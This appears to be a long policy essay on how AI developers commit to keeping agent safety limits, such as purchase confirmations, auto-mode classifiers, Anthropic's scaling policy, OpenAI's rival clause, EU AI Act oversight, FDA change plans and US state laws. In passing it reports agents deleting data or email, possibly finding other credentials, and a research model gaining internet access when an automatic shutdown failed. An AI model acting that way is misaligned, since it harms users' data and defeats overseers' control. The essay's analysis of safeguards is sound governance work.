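Accidents cannot show how often loosened limits cause harm, because nobody counts the sessions in which loosened limits did no harm. Suppose journalists have reported 20 accidents with coding agents, and the user had switched off approvals in ten of them. If a quarter of all sessions run without approvals, those sessions had accidents at three times the rate of the others, but if half do, the rates are the same.

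News coverage can distort the comparison further. An agent that destroys a company's data after someone has turned off every safeguard makes a better story than one that does so after a person clicked "approve". If journalists are three times as likely to report the first kind, that would account for the threefold difference in the example. Coverage also depends on who is involved. Yue's lost email became news largely because she worked on AI safety at Meta, and other people with the same problem may have told only their colleagues.

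The bias can also run in the other direction. Companies have reasons to keep accidents quiet, and a user who approved a harmful command may be too embarrassed to mention it. Some losses go unnoticed, such as a leaked password that an attacker uses months later. A small number of public accidents is therefore weak evidence that loosened limits are safe. Accidents that a change has prevented are just as hard to see. Nobody writes about a command that an automated reviewer blocked, or a rear-end collision that a car avoided by ignoring a false alarm.

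Evidence about motives is even scarcer, and it depends heavily on who investigates. The NTSB learned why Uber had removed the second operator because it could question the company and examine its records. No comparable investigator published an account of the Replit, Amazon or OpenClaw accidents. No commercial motive is documented in those cases, but that may be because there was none or because nobody with access to the records looked for one. Amazon and the *Financial Times* still disagree about how much Kiro contributed to the interruption in December 2025, and Amazon owns the access logs and messages that could settle the question.

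## What can a developer commit itself to in advance?

A company that launches an agent with a confirmation before every purchase usually intends to keep that confirmation. It can also foresee what will tempt it to remove the step, such as a rival without one, complaints about delays, or a long run without accidents. A company precommits when it acts now to make such a reversal hard, slow or impossible. AI companies have mostly relied on published promises, which their own leaders can revise, but some controls inside the product are harder to undo.

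### Ulysses, burnt bridges and floodplains

Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him, so that he could hear the Sirens' song without being lured to his death. The social theorist Jon Elster based an account of self-binding on this story in 1979. His *Ulysses Revisited* (2000) describes several ways people bind themselves, such as removing an option, making it more expensive, delaying it, or keeping themselves from knowing it exists. A developer could likewise withhold a payment card from its agent, promise refunds if it stops requiring the agent to get confirmation, require a month's notice of any change, or hide the sales figures from whoever judges the safety tests.

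The economist Thomas Schelling was more interested in how binding yourself affects other people. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy who sees this has to plan for it. Schelling wrote in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that "weakness is often strength" in bargaining. Most commitments are less final than a burnt bridge. *Commitment Tactics* (2009) analyses partial commitments, which people can revoke at some loss to themselves. It borrows Schelling's example of union officials who stir up their members before a wage negotiation. Once the members expect $2, the officials will find it hard to settle for $1.60.

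*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains why a sensible plan can fail even if nobody is weak-willed. Suppose a government wants to keep houses off a floodplain, so it announces that it will never build dams there. If people build houses anyway, dams become the best policy and the government builds them. People foresee this, so they ignore the announcement. Economists call a plan like this time-inconsistent, because it is the best plan when it is made but not when it has to be carried out.

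A promise to keep a confirmation has the same weakness. In the earlier example of two competing vendors, each gains $7 million by dropping the confirmation, whatever its rival does, so a vendor will keep its promise only if breaking it costs more than that. A vendor that binds itself alone may earn less than if neither had promised anything.

The vendor could instead promise to keep the confirmation for as long as its rival does. A rival that dropped its confirmation first would earn $107 million a year until the vendor noticed and followed, and $97 million a year afterwards, compared with $100 million if both kept it. Over one year, dropping it first pays only if the vendor takes more than about three and a half months (30% of the year) to follow. A conditional promise can therefore protect both confirmations if each vendor can quickly see what the other is doing, but if one drops its confirmation,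 the other will too.

Elster later doubted that organisations bind themselves as Ulysses did. In *Preface and Acknowledgments*, Elster (2000) credits a remark by his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, that political actors only ever want to tie other people's hands, not their own. Elster thought this too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitutions are essentially self-binding. He noted that Ulysses also constrained others, by putting wax in the rowers' ears.

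Managers who promise at launch that an agent will ask for confirmation may have left the company by the time a rival appears, so they are binding their successors rather than themselves. Ulysses' plan for sailing past the Sirens worked because his rowers had wax in their ears. They could not hear the song, so they had no reason to change course. Similarly, a company that wants to keep a limit on its agent needs the setting to be controlled by someone who gains nothing from loosening it.

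### Four tests of a commitment

These ideas suggest four questions to ask about any promise to keep a limit:

- Who can undo it? If the people under pressure can do so on their own, they have only stated an intention.
- What would it cost them? The cost has to exceed what they would gain.
- How soon would outsiders notice? Customers cannot object to a change they don't know about, and a rival cannot respond to one.
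- Does it allow justified change? Models improve, and a confirmation that once prevented damage can become a nuisance.

A commitment that is very hard to undo may prevent justified changes. Elster's chapter *Ulysses Unbound* (2009) quotes Spinoza on the kings of Persia, who could not repeal their own laws. Spinoza took the example from the Book of Daniel, where a king has to throw Daniel to the lions under a decree he already regrets.

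Rules can be conditional. *Rules vs. Discretion*, an explainer from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, contrasts a rule that requires the same action in all circumstances, such as never providing flood relief, with one that sets out in advance different responses for different circumstances. A developer can likewise promise to drop a confirmation step only if a particular test gives a particular result.

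### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-documented attempt by an AI company to bind itself is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which set out the safeguards that dangerous abilities would require. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

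Anthropic dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says Anthropic cannot commit to taking the industry-wide measures on its own. Anthropic's main reason was that the overall danger depends on every developer, so if it paused and others did not, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

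Anthropic (2026) also described practical problems in its announcement. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results were not enough to show that it was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and stronger models had appeared by the time the studies finished. Governments had moved slowly. Some safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic could have defined those levels so that it could easily meet them, but it thought that would defeat their purpose.

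Semafor reported that a board member contrasted the new approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some now disregarded every laboratory's safety promises. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and had already done so three times. That is a fair defence against the charge of breaking its word, but it also means the promise was never very binding.

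The policy is a weak commitment partly because everyone with the power to undo it feels the commercial pressure it was meant to resist. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them. Undoing it would bring bad publicity and lost trust, but that evidently was not enough to stop them.

Anthropic's policy does much better on visibility. The company has to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, with a record of what changed. Outsiders learn about its conduct more slowly, through redacted risk reports every three to six months. But Anthropic shares the full reports with most of its staff, who can report breaches anonymously. It also hires an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it followed its procedures.

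Anyone can look for drift in the public record. Anthropic lists eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2026. In the policy's first year, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and the next version extended the interval to six months. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stricter safeguards and, the same month, excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the security measures had to stop.

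Anthropic explained both changes. It said frequent deadlines had forced teams to rush their tests, and it judged that the main danger came from many people misusing the model rather than from the few employees able to steal it. These reasons are plausible, and Anthropic itself disclosed the missed deadline. But Alaska Airlines could also explain each longer gap between lubrications, so a log is most useful to readers who compare the latest version with the first.

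Anthropic kept some conditional promises. It will delay development as needed if it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will also delay to match its competitors' safeguards if every competitor with such a model has strong ones. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could feasibly copy, Anthropic promises a significant effort but not necessarily a delay. Anthropic needs to know what others are doing, like the vendor that keeps its confirmation as long as its rival does. It admits that it often won't know.

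The problem of ambiguous thresholds came up again in November. Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI progress, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said its newest released model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. If meeting a threshold can force a company to stop, the company has a reason to decide that doubtful cases fall short. Anthropic had less to lose by admitting that it met one because it no longer promised to pause.

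Nine months after giving up the promise, Anthropic paused anyway, delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). No security incident had forced it. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones.

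The delay is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up speed for safety, but it is not a commitment, because the company can end it at any time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls such measures first steps "which we hope to formalize over time". He also wants legislation that would bind his competitors. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't.

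### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The current design of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the April 2025 version, has included an exception from the start. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly, and judge that the change will not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

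The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model prevent less harm once attackers can use another. Critics fear a race to the bottom. OpenAI included the last condition to prevent one, but any margin over the rival would satisfy it, so the most careless company could still lead the others to lower their standards. Because OpenAI must announce a change, outsiders would learn of it quickly, but OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions hold.

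This argument doesn't apply to everyday confirmations. They protect OpenAI's customers from unwanted purchases even if a rival's agent buys things without asking. Some customers may leave for the faster product and lose this protection, but total accidents can still fall. If confirmations halve accidents and a fifth of users switch to a rival that is as risky as OpenAI's product would be without them, total accidents fall by 40%.

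Neither company wrote its framework with such confirmations in mind. Anthropic's policy covers the most severe harms, such as "existential threats". OpenAI's covers harms that involve thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the $50,000 per accident used earlier, it would take millions of accidents to cause that much financial damage. A company could therefore remove all confirmations from a shopping agent without breaking any promise in a framework like these.

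### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company announced in 2023, are closer to Ulysses' rowers, who could not hear the Sirens. They elect a majority of Anthropic's board but have no financial stake in the company, so that the people choosing those directors do not profit from faster growth.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust a larger role in the safety policy. The trustees can now request an outside review of a risk report, must approve the choice of reviewers, and receive regular briefings. But version 3.0 only requires the board to consult them on changes to the policy itself. The trust was already in place when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The trustees may have agreed with that change, so it does not prove that they were powerless.

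Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and presented this as a failsafe for an experimental arrangement. Critics objected that Anthropic had not published how large the majority had to be, so outsiders could not judge how easily shareholders could overrule the trust. Even a strong trust would do little to protect ordinary limits on agents, since a board is unlikely to discuss whether an agent should ask before deleting a branch.

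### Controls inside the product

A limit in software can be easy to check, because the agent either can take an action or can't. Someone can still change the software, so it matters who has that ability.

| Control | Who can reverse it | What that takes | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions the classifier never approves | The user, for one session; Anthropic, for everyone | Leaving auto mode; new rules | The classifier must recognise the action |
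| A starting mode pinned by an administrator | The employee, for one session | A keystroke or a startup option | It sets only where a session begins |
| Auto mode switched off by an administrator | The administrator | A change to the organisation's settings | People may approve prompts without reading them |
| A tool that always asks the user | The tool's developer | A new version of the tool | The same |
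| Credentials the agent never holds | Whoever controls the account | Granting access | The agent may find other credentials |
| Deletion that people can undo | Whoever runs the storage | A shorter retention period | People may notice the loss too late |

Anthropic designed the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode never to approve certain actions, including sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. Users can clear many other blocks by telling Claude that an action is allowed, but for this one they have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This stops an agent from talking a hurried user into allowing the action. An organisation can add actions to the list. Anthropic can also change the list for everyone, so the control constrains users much more than it constrains the company.

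Users can override a pinned default. A mode that someone types when starting Claude Code overrides the default in any settings file, so an administrator who wants to keep employees out of auto mode has to disable it. Since version 2.1.251, disabling it also removes auto mode from sessions already in progress. Before that, those sessions kept it until they ended.

Some tool developers can require a confirmation that users cannot pre-approve. If the developer of a connected tool marks it as needing user interaction, Claude Code in auto mode prompts the user instead of letting the classifier decide, even if a rule allows the tool. In a mode where nobody can respond, Claude Code blocks the action. A payment company could use this to require a click before every purchase, whatever Anthropic's default. The payment company's incentives are mixed, since it earns money when people buy things but may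 lose some when they dispute a charge.

Written rules that forbid a command match it only as someone wrote it, so they can miss shell commands that Claude runs in other forms when it writes code that calls several tools at once. Withholding a credential avoids this problem, because an agent with read-only access to a database cannot delete records however it words the command. The agent gains write access only if whoever controls the account deliberately grants it. In practice, people grant broad access to save time and forget to withdraw it, so the grant needs an end date.

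Being able to undo a deletion protects people only while the deleted data is kept. Suppose half of the people who lose a file notice within a week, half of the rest notice in the following week, and so on. Keeping deleted files for 30 days would let about 95% of them recover the file. If a manager cut that to seven days to save on storage, only half could, even though the agent's confirmation prompts and behavior would be unchanged.

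Products also differ in what happens when a control fails. If Anthropic's server returns no verdict on an action it should review, Claude Code denies the action. If auto mode is unavailable, the session starts in Manual mode. Codex, by contrast, can run without an organisation's cloud-managed rules if it fails to fetch them. A developer that makes its product default to the stricter setting when a control fails gives itself a reason to fix the control, because customers will complain.

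### Rules for changing a limit

One safeguard against later pressure is to fix the threshold for a release before anyone sees the data. Otherwise, a team that wants to remove a confirmation step can look at a disappointing miss rate and decide that it is acceptable. The team can also build its case on a difference that arose by chance. If it checks ten unrelated measures at the usual 5% significance level, it has about a 40% chance of finding at least one apparent difference when nothing has changed.

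However, fixed tests go out of date. In October 2024, Anthropic moved away from tests specified in advance because they might miss new dangers or prove too cautious. That is a good reason to let a team add tests at any time, but a weaker one for letting it lower a threshold after seeing the results. Setting a fixed date to review the threshold before the next round of tests would allow for new knowledge without encouraging the team to lower the threshold after the fact.

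A developer can give control of safety settings to a separate owner, whose pay and promotion do not depend on how many tasks the agent completes. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a similar job for catastrophic risks, and staff can report a possible breach to an executive who doesn't answer to that officer. For an agent product, the company could require the owner's approval before any change to a default or to the list of actions that need confirmation goes into the code. The owner may become too cautious, because colleagues will blame them for an accident but not for wasted time. The company can guard against that by requiring them to approve any change that passes the agreed test.

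Exceptions should expire. Suppose a team grants two exceptions a month to its rules on network access. If they are permanent, it will have 48 after two years. If each lapses after three months and the team renews a quarter of those that come up, it will have about eight at any time. Expiry also means that someone must explain why an exception is still needed, whereas a permanent one stays until somebody questions it.

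Another device is the error budget, which comes from site reliability engineering, the discipline Google developed for keeping online services running. If a team promises that its service will be available 99.9% of the time, the service may fail for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If failures use up those minutes, the team stops releasing new features and works on reliability. Engineers and product managers agree on the budget beforehand so that they don't have to argue about what each failure means.

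For an agent, a team could plant 1,000 dangerous actions a week in a test environment and allow 50 to get past all the limits combined. If more got through, the team would not loosen any more limits until it had fixed the problem. But an unused error budget can become an argument for taking more risk. Rasmussen expected people to use up safety margins in this way. Error budgets therefore suit mistakes that people can repair, and no company should set one for leaked medical records.

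A public log makes all this easier to check. Anthropic already keeps one, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, for its broader safety goals. It shows that in February 2026 the company set a goal that by January 2027 it would find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as outside researchers do, and that it had "moderate confidence" of success. Anthropic reported meeting the goal in October and left the original wording on display. It gave no equivalent explanation for its decision to let auto mode push code to a project's main branch. A log entry for that change could have given the old and new limits, the date, the reason and the test results.

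Rasmussen advised making the boundary of safe operation visible to the people working near it. A log does this best if each entry compares the new limit with both the previous limit and the one at launch. Before approving a change, a team should be able to see how many kinds of action needed a person's consent at launch, how many need it now, and how well the current checks perform on the same dangerous tasks.

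### A written rule for removing a purchase confirmation

Suppose a company launches a shopping agent that asks the user before every purchase. The company expects to want the agent to ask less often later, so at launch it publishes the following rule, with illustrative numbers.

| Part of the rule | What the company commits to |
|---|---|
| Scope | The agent may stop asking only about purchases under $50 that the seller will refund in full. It will always ask about gift cards, subscriptions and unfamiliar sellers. |
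| Metric | The share of purchases that the account holder did not want, according to a question sent two weeks later |
| Sample | 50,000 accounts, with one purchase from each. A random half keep the confirmation and the rest do without it. |
| Threshold | The company may remove the confirmation only if it can rule out, with 95% confidence, two or more extra unwanted purchases per 1,000. |
| Decision-maker | The head of payment safety, whose pay does not depend on sales. The chief executive can overrule them only with a published reason and 30 days' notice. |
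| Reversal | Each month the company asks about 10,000 purchases made without a confirmation. If buyers did not want 75 or more of them, software restores the confirmation for everyone. |
| Expiry | Permission to go without the confirmation ends after a year, or when the company changes the model. |

The threshold comes from comparing what users gain with what they lose. If a confirmation takes ten seconds and a user's time is worth $30 an hour, removing it saves about 8 cents per purchase. If an unwanted purchase costs the user $40 in lost time and money, two extra unwanted purchases per 1,000 also cost an average of about 8 cents per purchase, so any larger increase would leave users worse off.

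The sample size follows from a version of the earlier formula. Suppose users do not want five in every 1,000 purchases even when the agent asks first. If removing the confirmation makes no difference, the number of answers the company needs from each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.005 × 0.995 ÷ 0.002² ≈ 19,500

With 25,000 accounts in each group, a harmless removal of the confirmation would have at least an 80% chance of passing, even if a fifth of people don't reply. A removal that added two unwanted purchases per 1,000 would pass only about 2.5% of the time. If the result is unclear, the confirmation stays, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to remove it. The team must also wait for the full sample, because stopping at the first good week would make a lucky result much more likely.

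The monthly check catches large problems quickly. At the normal rate of five per 1,000, the company would expect 50 unwanted purchases among the 10,000, and the count would reach 75 by chance less than once in 1,000 months. If the rate doubled, the check would restore the confirmation within a month more than 99% of the time. If the rate rose to seven per 1,000, the check would restore it in only about 30% of months, but the chance of that happening within half a year would be 87%.

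The automatic part of a commitment needs its own tests. Fortune (2026) reported on September 2 that OpenAI had introduced monitoring that would pause its research models if staff could not resolve an alert within 30 minutes. Later that month, an automatic shutdown failed when a research model gained internet access. The shopping company should deliberately trigger its reversal every few months and check that the confirmations come back.

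Suppose a rival launches an agent that never asks before buying. Under the rule, this would not count as evidence of safety, but the company could start its trial at once. With 5,000 qualifying purchases a day from different accounts, it could fill both groups in ten days and have results two weeks later. Keeping its commitment would delay the company by less than a month, which few rivals could turn into a lasting lead. If the trial failed, the company would lose some impatient customers and would know how many unwanted purchases it was preventing.

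The rule has limits. Some people will not remember whether they wanted a $12 cable. If an agent deletes files on a shared server, a survey of users would miss the colleagues who lost their work, so the company would have to ask them too. The chief executive could also abolish the rule, although the notice period makes that slower and more public. The company can make abolishing it harder by writing the rule into its contracts with business customers, who could then enforce it.

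## Can law and outside reviewers keep a limit in place?

A chief executive can abolish a company's own rule but not a law. So far, few laws written for AI govern whether a coding or browsing agent must ask permission before acting. The European Union's oversight duties cover a list of sensitive uses and do not start until December 2027, and the main American state laws concern catastrophes. Older laws on deception and defective products cover more situations, but they usually apply only after something has gone wrong.

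### What the EU requires of human oversight

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider (the company that develops the system) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, override it and bring it to a safe stop. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

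Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action. Its only confirmation requirement covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two people must confirm those results before anyone acts on them, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities. The provider of a high-risk agent could therefore replace human confirmation with automated review, as long as people could still monitor, overrule and stop the agent. It is unclear how many actions one person can "effectively" oversee, and no court will have to decide that until the duty takes effect.

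### Does an ordinary agent count as high-risk?

The high-risk category covers safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and certain uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The eight areas do not include programming, shopping or email. The European Commission says that systems outside the Act's categories face no requirements. When it proposed the Act, the estimate was that 85% of AI systems would face none.

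A general-purpose agent is harder to classify because people can use it for almost anything. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for comment in May, focus on how the provider presents the product. If a company markets an agent as broadly useful and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission would treat it as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not help if the advertising showed a recruiter using the agent to rank applicants. On this reading, an agent sold only for programming would probably avoid the high-risk classification, while one sold for every kind of office work might not. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

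Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a company that gives all its employees a general assistant. Some personnel staff use it to summarise CVs and compare candidates, and it is unclear whether that makes the company the provider of a high-risk system. An agent with access to the company's files could also take on such work by itself, although nobody deployed it for that purpose. Schnurr thinks the Act fits this case poorly because it assigns responsibility according to what people intended. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series that included the paper, but the difficulty is real regardless of that funding.

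Whether an agent asks for confirmation does not affect whether it is classified as high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox points out that under the draft guidelines, human involvement cannot take a system out of the high-risk category. By the same logic, removing a confirmation cannot put a system into it. Even for a high-risk agent, Article 14 is aimed at risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Unfairly rejecting a job applicant is such a risk, but deleting a code branch or buying an unwanted pair of shoes usually isn't.

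The model inside an agent comes under separate rules. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that different companies may be responsible for the agent and for the model it runs on. The European Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether the model poses a systemic risk. If the model does, its provider must manage the risks of agentic use. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a related commitment, under which providers must assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The commitment resembles giving safety settings a separate owner, but it covers only large-scale harm.

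### When a loosened limit needs a new assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements. *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". *Article 3* defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

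The definition should make gradual drift harder because it compares the changed system with the one the provider first assessed. Ten small changes should therefore count as much as one large change with the same total effect.

Changes that the provider planned and assessed beforehand do not count as substantial. Article 43 expressly applies this rule to systems that continue to learn after release, which *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage, describes as adapting automatically. Most changes to agents, however, happen when an employee replaces the model or edits a setting. For those, a provider would have to rely on the general definition and show that it had planned the change in the first assessment. It might have written, for example, that a recruitment agent would stop asking for approval before rejecting incomplete applications once its error rate fell below a stated level.

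This exemption rewards planning, but providers can exploit it because, as Schnurr notes, they choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A first assessment that listed every conceivable loosening as planned would leave little for a later one to review. In seven of the eight listed areas, providers also assess themselves, with no outside body involved.

Schnurr suggests that official guidance should list changes to safeguards and to human oversight among those that may be substantial. A provider would then at least have to consider whether removing a confirmation step was a substantial change before doing it. He also describes a case of Rasmussen's problem of layered defences that testing each product separately would not catch. A hospital uses one vendor's software to score patients' risk before surgery and another vendor's to monitor them afterwards, with alarms that depend on the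 first score. If the first vendor improves its scoring under an approved plan, the alarms may work less well even though nobody has changed them.

An agent outside the high-risk category has no first assessment, so the Act provides no baseline for judging whether its limits have loosened.

### The postponed timetable

On July 8, 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the duties for high-risk systems. The start date moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for regulated products. One stated reason was that technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard for high-risk systems by then.

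The high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market when they start only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If a private company launched a recruitment agent in 2026 that required confirmation before each rejection, and removed that requirement in November 2027, the duties would not apply to the change. They would not apply to the agent later either, unless its design changed significantly. Companies therefore have a reason to loosen limits before the deadline.

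The amendments also strengthened enforcement. The EU's AI Office now has sole authority over most systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for the agents they sell. The office can fine a provider, order it to withdraw a system, and, during an investigation, make the provider's commitments binding. If a provider offered to keep a confirmation step and the office accepted, the provider could no longer drop it on its own. For a large company, fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

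### How medical software changes by plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the closest working model for changing a safety-critical product without repeated approval. A medical device maker ordinarily needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect safety. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, lets the maker submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without another submission.

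In its final guidance on AI software, from December 2024, the FDA asks device makers for an update plan with three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and release the update, including the scores each change must reach. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. Updates must not change the device's intended use. If an update fails its test, the maker should record the failure and not release the update. A maker that departs from the plan may be selling the device illegally.

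Suppose software that flags possible strokes on brain scans works with two brands of scanner. Its maker could plan to add a third brand and promise to do so only if the software catches at least 95% of strokes on 500 new scans. The maker could not use that plan to let the software dismiss scans that no doctor had seen, because this would change what the software is for.

Section 515C also protects against drift, using a kind of rule that NASA's engineers did not have for O-ring damage. A new device can often reach the market because it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has a change plan, the applicant may compare its product only with the version the FDA reviewed, not with versions the maker changed later under the plan.

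By 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices, but only a small minority had one of these plans. Makers keep the detailed test results in their own records, so outsiders can't count how often a planned change made a device worse. The plans show that a regulator and a company can agree on a test in advance, but there is little public evidence about whether patients end up safer.

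The method would suit an agent's confirmations well. The earlier rule for a shopping agent, with its fixed sample and threshold, is already close to a modification protocol. But under this method, an outside reviewer would have to accept the threshold before launch, and the company would break the law if it ignored the result. Reviewing every agent this way would take far more staff than any AI regulator has, so the method makes most sense for a few serious actions, such as payments or changes to medical records.

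### Safety frameworks in California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies mainly to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. If they materially change the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

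Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law and set its start date as January 1, 2027. Companies must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

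Under these laws, a company can be penalised for breaking its published framework, but it remains free to rewrite it. Nothing in SB 53 would have stopped Anthropic's February 2026 decision to give up its promise to pause. A company can also give notice up to 30 days after the change, so customers and employees may not get a chance to object beforehand.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A changed confirmation default would almost never qualify. The law usually would not apply at all to a company that builds an agent on another developer's model.

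The exception is a limit a company has written into its framework. If a laboratory's framework relied on human approval to keep an agent from attacking other computers, the laboratory would have to keep that approval or publish a revised framework. Even then, the penalty may be too small. In the earlier example of two competing vendors, each gained $7 million by dropping a confirmation, so a single $1 million fine would not change the decision, though bad publicity might.

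The state laws also face political opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but Congress could override the law or a court could strike it down.

### When a product stops matching its claims

Laws against deception apply to all software and have no 50-death threshold. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits.

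One FTC case involved a warning box in Apple's Safari browser, which asked users who clicked a Zoom meeting link whether they wanted to open the Zoom app. In 2018 Zoom used an update to install hidden software that bypassed the box on Mac computers. Zoom later defended this as a way to save users a click. The FTC alleged that removing this safeguard without adequate notice was unfair, and that Zoom had also misled people about its encryption. The settlement, reached in November 2020, required Zoom to review its updates for security flaws and make sure they did not interfere with other companies' security features.

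The Zoom case shows that a regulator can treat the removal of a single click as a serious matter. But the case was settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's legal theory, and Zoom paid no fine. The FTC generally cannot impose a civil penalty for a first offence of this kind, but it can seek one when a company breaks an existing order. In 2009 Facebook changed its privacy settings and made public some information that users had kept private. It settled with the FTC, and the resulting order required it to get users' consent before overriding their privacy choices. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking that order.

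A company can avoid most deception claims by announcing what it has changed. Anthropic published its new default for Claude Code in advance, so a customer would struggle to show that it had hidden the change. A claim would be stronger if a setting's label didn't match what the product does, as with the "Needs approval" setting that did not stop Claude from creating an email draft. A regulator would still have to show that users reasonably expected a prompt and that its absence mattered to them. Deception law therefore pushes companies to describe their limits accurately or promise less, but it doesn't oblige them to keep any particular limit.

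### Liability, recalls and insurance

Liability could give vendors a reason to keep confirmations even if no regulator had thought about them. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. A manufacturer remains responsible for defects that arise from updates under its control, so it could not defend itself by showing that the agent was safe at launch. If an update removed a confirmation and the agent then deleted someone's family photographs, the owner could claim for the lost data. A software company could not claim for a lost shared branch, because the directive compensates only individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes.

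American law is less settled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot to go ahead, but the parties settled before a trial could decide whether the app was defective. Product liability also rarely covers purely financial losses, so a business has to rely on its contract with the vendor, which usually caps damages. A company that deploys an agent may be easier to hold responsible. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia made Air Canada compensate a customer its chatbot had misinformed, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

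A Tesla crash case shows how a court might divide the blame when a user was supposed to be supervising. A driver using Autopilot reached for a dropped phone, and the car killed a woman at the roadside. In August 2025 a Florida jury assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to the driver and a third to Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

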